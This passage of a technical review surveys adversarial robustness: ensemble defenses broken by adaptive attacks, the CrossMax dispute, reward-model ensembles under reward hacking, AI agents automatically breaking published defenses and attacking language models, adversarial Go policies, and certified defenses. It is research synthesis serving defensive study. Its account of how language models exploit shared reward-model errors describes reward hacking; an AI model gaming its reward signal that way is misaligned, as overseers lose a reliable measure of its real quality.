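The second ensemble trained its members to disagree about the less likely classes. Its developers reported 48% accuracy at a smaller budget of 0.01, using attacks that stopped after ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, lowered it to 0%. The third ensemble took a majority vote of three networks, two of which used very coarse arithmetic. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three outputs and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

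*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) improved the yes-or-no design and found it more robust than ordinary ensembles, but noted that most ensemble defenses remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), combining 50 noisy runs of one network raised accuracy by about 8 points over a single run under weak attacks but lowered it under strong ones. This is probably because, once most runs give the wrong answer, the combined answer is reliably wrong, while a single run is sometimes right by luck.

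*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an earlier case in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. By 2025, later analysis had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses were ineffective.

### The CrossMax dispute

In August 2024, a new kind of ensemble looked like an exception. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) aimed to build an "anti-Goodhart" ensemble, a rule for combining scores that would hold up against someone trying to exploit it. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

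Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense first makes copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, then stacks the copies into one input. Simple classifiers attached to many of the network's layers then each score the input. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack which changes the network's final answer from "dog" to "car" usually leaves the scores from earlier layers favouring "dog".

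A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the third-highest in the released code. Suppose two layers score an attacked photograph of a dog 2 and 3 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", while a third scores it 0 for "dog" and 20 for "cat". A plain average gives 1.7 for "dog" and 6.7 for "cat". After CrossMax's first step, the scores are 0, 0 and −20 for "dog" and −2, −3 and 0 for "cat". The second step changes nothing here. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", so "dog" wins and the one badly fooled layer no longer decides the outcome.

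Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their models, without adversarial training, reached robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They measured this with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. The models that other researchers could train from the released code scored 62% and 48%. There was also reason to think the gradients were sound, because maximizing the score for a class from a blank image produced recognisable features of that class, as it does with many adversarially trained networks.

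Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, tested the defense's original evaluation before attacking the defense. They retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack from that evaluation. It found one only 60% of the time. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made adversarial examples for this easier model and tried them on the real defense. This cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33%, and averaging the gradients over the defense's randomness cut it to 27.5%. After further rounds of PGD on the complete defense, they reported 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

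Those last figures were wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to the repeated rounds. Each round stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but that image was the previous round's output. The total change was about 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after twenty, when noise overwhelms the picture. Zhang and co-author Florian Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. Their corrected paper gives 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

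The correction matters, but the defense still lost most of its claimed robustness. The 11% on CIFAR-10 is about what guessing would score. The 14% on CIFAR-100 is well above guessing but far below the roughly 43% that the best adversarially trained network had reached. Fort reports a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense that uses all 54 layers of a larger network.

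Fort also showed a lecture audience two images attacked within the budget and asked them to pick each one's class from a short list. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. This agrees with the finding of Bartoldson and colleagues that changes of 8/255 can alter the true class of a small image, though two images are too few to show how often this happens. For maximizing a score, the more important result is that the defense produced recognisable pictures despite having little resistance to small changes, so attractive output from an optimizer is weak evidence of robustness.

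#### A defense built to fool the test

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, showed how misleading a standard robustness score can be. They put a small denoising network in front of a finished classifier and trained only the denoiser, very gently, for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser barely changed the image, but it masked the gradient. Attacks that only query the model still worked, so the team combined three such models and used one at random for each query. When the underlying classifiers had light adversarial training, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was only 18.2% on adversarial examples made for the same classifiers without the denoisers. RobustBench does not accept randomized models, so this ensemble could not have topped the public leaderboard, but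 researchers do run AutoAttack on such models themselves.

Boytsov and colleagues also tested whether ensembles are more robust when their members have different architectures. Ordinary PGD fooled randomized ensembles of three networks with the same architecture almost every time. Ensembles of three adversarially trained networks with different architectures kept about 65% accuracy against it. Under AutoAttack, however, the accuracy of these mixed ensembles was between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average for their individual members under PGD.

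| Ensemble | Images and budget | Accuracy in the first tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (Tramèr and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57% | under 5% |
| Trained to disagree (Tramèr and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| CrossMax, released code (Zhang and colleagues, corrected) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62% | 11% |
| CrossMax, released code (Zhang and colleagues, corrected) | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 48% | 14% |
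| Random choice of three with denoisers (Boytsov and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 90.8% | 18.2% |

### Ensembles of reward models

Language models are routinely trained to raise the scores that reward models give them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reviews two 2023 studies that tested ensembles of reward models as a defense. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles often reduce over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality does not. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, and that they helped more when their members already differed before learning to score answers. But all the members shared some failures, which the language model could still exploit.

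A formula shows how much shared errors cost. If each of J reward models makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of two models have an average correlation ρ, then the error of their mean score has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

Four models with independent errors (ρ = 0) cut the variance to a quarter. Afrin and Shihab measured four real models and found them equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. Adding more models with the same correlation would never make the ensemble equivalent to more than 1.8 independent models.

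The loss from correlated errors grows under search. Suppose a program samples K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score across the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overestimate of that answer's quality, apart from any constant offset, is at most √(2v · log K), where v is the variance from the formula above. If the bound for one reward model reaches the highest acceptable value at 1,000 answers, the bound for four independent models would reach it at a trillion. With the measured correlation, four models would reach it at about 32,000 answers, and even an unlimited number of models would reach it at about 250,000. The bound assumes that large errors are at least as rare as on a bell curve, and it does not in general cover a language model that changes as it trains against the scores.

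An ensemble's own scores cannot reveal an error that all its models share. If every model overrates confident-sounding answers by the same amount, the scores agree exactly as they would if confident answers really were better, and only an outside measure of quality can tell the two cases apart. Disagreement among the models indicates errors that averaging would largely remove anyway.

Afrin and Shihab also compared rules for combining five reward models on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was correct for 37% of the 120 test problems. The best single reward model selected a correct answer for 7.5% of the 120 problems, the average of the five models for 10.0%, and the minimum for 10.8%. The test had too few problems to show whether the average or the minimum is better. Ensembling did more to stop the scores from overstating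 quality than to improve the selection of answers.

Later work discusses the same weakness. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against an ensemble of n unbiased members approaches the best achievable true reward, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. It adds that developers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, so their errors are correlated. Most of the variants that *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews are meant to reduce computation or make the members more varied. Some give a single network several scoring heads, and others average the parameters of several reward models.

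*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against every possible reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. This covers many more kinds of error than a handful of trained models does. But correlation is an average over many outputs, so it can be high even if a reward is badly wrong about a few extreme ones.

### Attackers stronger than the ones tried

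Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needed its own attack. AI systems have since begun to produce them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of 51 defenses from published research and 24 simplified ones from a course. An agent succeeded if it cut a defense's accuracy to less than half of its normal level within the usual perturbation budget. The best agent broke 21% of the research defenses, and attempts cost at most a few dollars each. In the later conference version, one model broke 30% of the research defenses, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course defenses.

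Some of the research defenses had already been broken in published work that the models might have seen in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much. The agents often failed for mundane reasons. For example, no agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete software library. These figures also come from models of 2025 or earlier. In *Claudini* (2026), an automated research system devised its own attacks on language models, and they outperformed all of the more than thirty existing attacks in the comparison.

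Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack shows a defense can fail, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Robust accuracy therefore applies only to attackers no stronger than those already tried. Anyone who maximizes an ensemble's combined score is running an adaptive attack on it, even unintentionally. The search works on the complete score, including any minimum, vote or randomness, and continues as long as the score rises. If it is better at finding high scores than the attacks used in testing, the test results are a poor guide to what it will find. Gradient masking is especially dangerous here because a weak optimizer gets stuck, which makes the target look safe, while a stronger optimizer can still reach the false positives.

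Adversarial training has the best record of the empirical defenses. The attacks that broke other defenses of its time barely weakened the network of Mądry and colleagues, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes the method as holding up in 2026, despite the extra computation it requires and its loss of clean accuracy. Many skilled people have failed to break it in nearly nine years, which is good evidence that it resists attackers like them, but much weaker evidence that it would resist an optimizer that searches better than they can.

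## Attacks of a kind the training did not include

Adversarial training has held up well against attacks that make the same kind of change as those used in training, usually a small adjustment to every pixel. Maximizing a classifier's score doesn't require an optimizer to keep to such changes. It can also warp an image, recolour it, cover part of it or build a new one. Anyone who wants to maximize a classifier's score therefore needs to know how far robustness to one kind of change carries over to others.

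### Snow, fog and coloured polygons

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks against eight attacks at various strengths, using a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them on attacks not used in their training. Three of the attacks limit the L∞, L2 or L1 norm of the change (the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes). The other five warp the image, alter its compressed JPEG form, or add fog, snow or a patterned noise called Gabor noise. These five follow gradients as PGD does, but adjust the settings of the effect instead of the pixels. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness of the snowflakes and the direction in which they fall. Light snow optimized this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

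To compare attacks of different strengths, Kang and colleagues scored a network on each attack by adding up its accuracy at six strengths and dividing by the best total that adversarial training against that attack could reach. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained against that attack. The last column below averages the scores on the six attacks other than L∞ and L2.

| Training (Kang and colleagues) | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Average score on six other attacks |
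|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, up to 4 pixel levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, up to 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, up to 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ up to 16 and L2 up to 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training helps against unfamiliar attacks, but harder training against L∞ attacks eventually makes a network worse at resisting them. In OpenAI's example, hardening a network against L∞ attacks at first raises its resistance to L1 attacks, then lowers it. The usual L∞ test would not reveal the decline, because the L∞ score was still rising when the average on the other attacks began to fall. L2 training carried over best to other attacks. Adding L∞ attacks to it doubled the computation and raised the best average by only 0.2 points.

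In a 2023 rewrite of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the set to nineteen attacks and built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, from eight of them. Its score is the average accuracy across the eight. A normally trained ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, scored 1.6%. Training it against L∞ changes raised the score to 10.0%, or 13.9% with L2 changes instead. A larger network trained against L∞ changes of 4/255 kept 57.1% accuracy under that attack but averaged 25.8% on the benchmark. Its accuracy was 52.6% under the JPEG attack and 8.1% under one that lays coloured polygons over the picture.

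DINOv2, a network trained on a very large collection of images without any adversarial training, had the top score, 27.7%, but still failed on nearly three in four attacked images. Another network without adversarial training scored 19.2%, although it failed on every image under the L∞ attack. Some of the resistance to unfamiliar attacks evidently comes from learning to interpret images better in general.

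Kaufmann and colleagues also tried several ways to protect against more kinds of attack. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, blending training images with highly patterned ones raised the score of an L∞-trained network from 37.3% to 45.1%. A method that learns its own training noise to cover several norms reached 51.1%. Single-norm training did about as well, at 51.5%, with a thousand times more images, all of them synthetic.

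### Training against several kinds at once

A possible remedy is to train the network on every known attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried two versions of this. The first trains the network on whichever attack raises its loss most on each image, and the second trains it on all the attacks together. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained the first way usually made 5 to 10 percentage points more errors than networks trained to resist only one attack.

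The failure was worse on the digits. A network trained against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that do not use gradients. It had learned to resist L∞ changes, but to mask its gradients against the other two. Adversarial training with strong attacks can therefore make a network look safer than it is, as happened with many other defenses. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points, which could lower some of their reported accuracies further.

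Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on some data no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. Suppose each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 that average 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other. The sum of the weak features averages 200 for the first class and −200 for the second, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 98% of the time.

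An L∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 cannot flip the strong feature, but can shift the sum of the weak ones from 200 to −200. An L1 attacker whose changes total at most 2 can flip the strong feature, but can move the weak sum by at most 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attacker but not the L1 attacker, and one that relies on the weak features resists the L1 attacker but not the L∞ attacker. Averaged over both attackers, every classifier, including one that uses both kinds of feature, has an error rate of at least 50%, which is what always naming the same class would give. Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the conflict is unavoidable for real photographs, which are far more complex.

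A list of every individual attack may still leave out their combinations. A linear classifier that resists each of two norm-limited attacks also resists any blend of them in which each attack's budget shrinks in proportion to its share. But Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on the same kind of simple data, an attacker who blends pixel noise with a small rotation or shift does more damage than one who must choose between them.

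### Measuring what people would notice

Instead of lengthening the list, one can change how the budget measures a change. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to train against every change that a person would not notice. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximated it with a neural network. They ran two images through an image classifier, listed the rescaled activity of its internal layers for each, and took the straight-line distance between the two lists:

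d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list for image x. A slight warp can change many pixel values by a lot while leaving the picture looking the same, so a pixel norm treats it as large. A perceptual distance can treat it as small. In a survey of online workers, this distance agreed well with how noticeable people found seven kinds of attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network against image changes that stayed within a set limit on this distance. They tested it with five attacks it had not trained on (L∞, L2, warping, recolouring and JPEG), and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. On a hundred ImageNet classes, the network got 32.5% of images right by this measure, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against L2 changes and 0.5% for one trained against L∞ changes.

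The gain was smaller on the ImageNet-UA attacks, many of which people can easily see. Kaufmann and colleagues found that perceptual training raised average accuracy on a hundred-class version to 26.2%, from 22.6% for the best training with a norm. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised it to 29.5%. The smaller gain fits the method's aim, which is to resist changes people wouldn't notice. That aim doesn't cover a visible sticker on a photograph of a dog, even though the photograph still shows a dog.

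Widening the budget to take in visible changes brings in a different error, because some visible changes turn the dog into something else.

### When the label should have changed

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) begins with a handwritten 3. Changing 20 of its 784 pixels turns it into a 5, since the two digits differ mainly in which side the upper stroke is on. A classifier that labels the original correctly and is robust to every change of up to 20 pixels must therefore mislabel the new image as a 3.

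Adversarial training with an L2 budget trains a classifier to ignore changes to an image up to that size. If the budget is smaller than the smallest change that turns the image into a recognisable member of another class, larger changes that leave the class alone may still fool the classifier. If the budget is bigger, the classifier learns to ignore a change that alters the class. No single L2 budget avoids both errors, because a change that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple can have the same L2 size as noise that people barely see.

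A distance that matched human judgment perfectly would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had it could label a new input by finding the nearest labelled example. A better perceptual distance therefore partly solves the original problem, and a learned one can be wrong in the same ways as any other learned model.

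To measure the error, the researchers altered images of digits, within a set limit, so that people would read them as different digits. A program aligned a digit of another class with the original, then altered the original to look more like it. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of its range, this changed the label that people gave in 37% of cases. When a member of the team edited digits by hand within the same limit, the label changed in 88% of cases. Forty people judged the images.

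The robust networks did worse than the ordinary one on the program's images that had changed people's answers. At the 0.4 budget, the ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of these images, while one robust network agreed on only 8%, although earlier tests had measured its robust accuracy at that budget as 60%.

Another network was mathematically proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change within 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images, including those that people still gave the original label, but matched people's answers on only 63%. On the 50 images edited by hand, it matched people's answers 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the budget alters what the digit is.

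Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem because the digit collection contains neat, centred digits and few ambiguous ones. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that networks can use cues that are associated with a class in this collection but do not define it. A large number of bright pixels, for instance, is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect the count. Adversarial training discourages a network from using the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, but it can encourage the network to use a crude cue like this one. An optimizer could then raise the score for "8" by adding bright pixels in no particular shape.

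These experiments used digits because they were the only images on which anyone had achieved robustness to such large changes. The usual ImageNet budget, 4/255, is about a twenty-fifth of 0.4. But even budgets below 0.1 made networks trained on digits do worse than an ordinary network on the altered images. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced the harm but did not remove it.

### A game with undisputed labels

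Go is a useful test of adversarial training when labels are not in doubt, because the rules determine who has won. In digit recognition, by contrast, people can disagree about whether a smudged digit is a 3 or a 5. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

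*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, which won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo using 4,096 visits. The program lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly judges to be safe, then captures the ring. It is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers learned to play this "cyclic" attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs with it.

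KataGo's developer responded with a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions based on the attack. The new versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

One adversary learned an entirely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from recovering. Training this adversary took 6% of the computation used to train its victim. Another adversary found a new version of the cyclic attack. KataGo's developer added positions from both adversaries to the program's training in February 2024, but by May another cyclic attack was beating the updated program in more than half of their games.

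Tseng and colleagues also tested a more thorough defense of their own. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. At 256 visits, each new version soon beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games, but the final version still lost to new attacks. A third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts directly. The transformer version also lost to a cyclic attack.

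| Defended program (Tseng and colleagues) | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
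| After nine rounds | the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim. People see the cyclic attacks as small variations on one idea, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them. The defended programs learned to handle the variations in their training, but they did not learn a general defense.

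The defenses did make attacks harder. The program from the nine-round defense lost 81% of games to its adversary when it used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took little compute, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

A Go program chooses a sequence of moves and can search longer when a position is hard, while a concept classifier only scores each input. These differences affect how much the Go results prove about classifiers. But the program also contains a learned evaluator of positions, and the adversary wins by steering the game towards positions that the evaluator scores incorrectly, much as an optimizer finds a classifier's false positives.

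Most of the differences should make Go easier to defend. The adversary can only play legal moves, and in these experiments it could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters or follow its gradients. The rules also determine the correct result of every practice game. Self-play, however, should make Go harder to defend, because a program that learns this way mostly meets opponents that play as it does. After the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspected that this was the cause of the failures. A classifier trained on varied photographs may have fewer blind spots of that sort.

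### Dai's argument about attack sets and labels

In 2024, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected in a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and correct labels. When an optimizer can rearrange the world, the list has no natural limit, and an input can no longer be assumed to have the same label as the nearest labelled example.

Adversarial training fails if the attack budget is too large. In the training formula of Mądry and colleagues, if the budget lets the attacker turn any image into any other, the attacked versions of a dog photograph include a perfect photograph of a cat, still labeled "dog", and vice versa. Whatever score the classifier gives an image, training penalizes it under one label or the other. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss answers "50% dog" for every image.

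A small budget avoids this contradiction only if nearby inputs share a label. Photographs that differ by a few pixel levels mostly do, but plans and actions that differ slightly often don't. For example, an instruction to give a patient 10 milligrams of a drug differs by one character from an instruction to give 100.

Dai did not expect human labelling to fill the gap, because it is slow and people can be fooled too. It seemed to Dai that adversarial training treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on particular features, and that a real solution would need a better understanding of how human values should extend to new situations.

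The best reply is that training only has to cover what the optimizer in use can reach. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that this "adversary" may be as simple as gradient descent. The results for L2 and perceptual training also show some robustness to attacks not used in training. People would not have to label every possible strange input, because training could use the ones a search turns up, as in Christiano's 2018 proposal. Another commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that people handle unfamiliar cases through deliberate experiment and discussion as well as perception. People who label inputs this way should be harder to fool than people who only glance at them, though they would take longer.

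Go is close to the ideal case for this reply. The rules define every move an attacker can make and label every game automatically, and the nine-round defense kept adding new attacks to the training. A fresh adversary still won most of its games at 512 visits. Adversarial training can therefore fail even when the set of possible attacks is defined and labels are available. The bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. For a human concept, labelling the attacks would take additional work.

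The reply is more convincing for a weak optimizer whose methods stay fixed, because developers can run it in advance, label what it finds and train the classifier until the optimizer stops finding new false positives. But an optimizer that keeps learning after the classifier's training ends could, like the fresh Go adversaries, reach kinds of input that the training did not cover. Developers would have to notice when this happened and stop the optimizer before it acted on the classifier's score.

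## Certified defenses and theorems about robust classification

A certified defense classifies an input, computes a radius, and proves that no change smaller than that radius alters the classification. Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. No attacker can lower this figure, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes as a lower bound on robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between this bound and the accuracy under the best known attack, which can only fall as attackers improve. If such proofs could cover every input that an optimizer can reach, the optimizer's strength would no longer matter.

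### Passing bounds through the layers

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to each sum. Bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and uses it to compute the range of every number in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the scores. If the lowest possible "dog" score is still above the highest possible score for any other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

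Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The first pixel can then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. If the first layer computes their sum and their difference, the sum lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and the difference between 0 and 0.4. If the final score is the sum minus the difference, it cannot fall below 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If any score above 0 counts as "dog", this proves that the attacker cannot change the classification.

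The bound is looser than it could be because bound propagation allows the sum and the difference to take their worst values together, though no single image produces both. The sum minus the difference is twice the second pixel, which never falls below 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, bound propagation would fail to certify an answer that no attack can change.

This slack tends to build up over many layers. Exact methods avoid it, but the exact problem is NP-complete for common networks, so every known exact method can take impractically long on large ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. Nobody had made layer-by-layer bounds work on networks large enough for ImageNet either.

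A cheaper approach keeps only one number per layer. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most by which it can magnify a distance, so inputs a distance r apart have outputs at most L × r apart. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network, and the certified L2 radius is then

(top score − runner-up score) / (L√2).

In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants is usually so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Engineers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1, often by restricting the weights to rotations and reflections, which leave distances unchanged. They then train the network to score the right class well above the others. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary and a constrained network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of at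 most 0.07 erased that lead. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it only needs the classifier's answers. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the original classifier names most often. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most common class has probability pA and the runner-up pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

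R = (σ/2) · (z(pA) − z(pB)),

where z is the inverse normal distribution function. It gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of the curve lies, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. This overlap limits how much the original classifier's class probabilities can differ between the two clouds. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the change. In the example, a change of size 0.3 could then lower the top class's probability from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the runner-up may overtake it. Nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about the original classifier.

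Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It runs 100 noisy copies through the network and takes the most common class as its candidate. It then runs 100,000 more and calculates a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and a radius, calculated with one minus the bound in place of pB. Otherwise it abstains. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time.

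Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The risk is small for one photograph, but a search through a million candidates could produce as many as a thousand false certificates, and selecting for large radii might favour them.

#### How far 0.64 reaches

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 0.64 can alter a thousand pixel values by about 5 levels each on the 255-step scale, or every value in a 224 by 224 photograph by less than half a level. Davis gives the distance between two typical ImageNet pictures as about 130, or 200 times as far.

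More sampling would not close the gap. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower limit for pA is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example. If two photographs 130 apart get different answers, their certified regions cannot overlap, so their radii can be at most 65 each. Certifying a radius of 65 with σ = 0.5 would take more than 10^3,600 noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be about 17, and noise that strong would hide a picture whose brightness only runs from 0 to 1.

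### Certified accuracy today

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks to two billion parameters. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. The table lists the LipNeXt results beside those of BRONet (2025) and the 2019 smoothing results of Cohen and colleagues, who certified a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures.

| Method | Images | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
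|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| BRONet, 2025 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| BRONet, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
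| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies fewer ImageNet images than smoothing did in 2019, but its certificates have no sampling error and need only one run of the network. Larger networks also do better. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

The 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 75% that adversarially trained networks have reached under attack, but it covers much smaller changes to the image. An L∞ change of 8/255, the budget for the 75%, can have an L2 size of 1.74, twelve times the radius of 0.14 used for the 81.7%.

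Certificates can use distances other than pixel norms. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites a classifier that compares images with stored examples and certifies 40.5% of CIFAR-10 under a learned perceptual distance. Text is harder to certify because attention, the operation that language models use to relate words to one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This matters for reward models, which are usually transformers.

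A program that issues certificates can also have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified a digit classifier as robust on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common source of error is a method that estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If the method stops too early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large.

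### What a certificate covers

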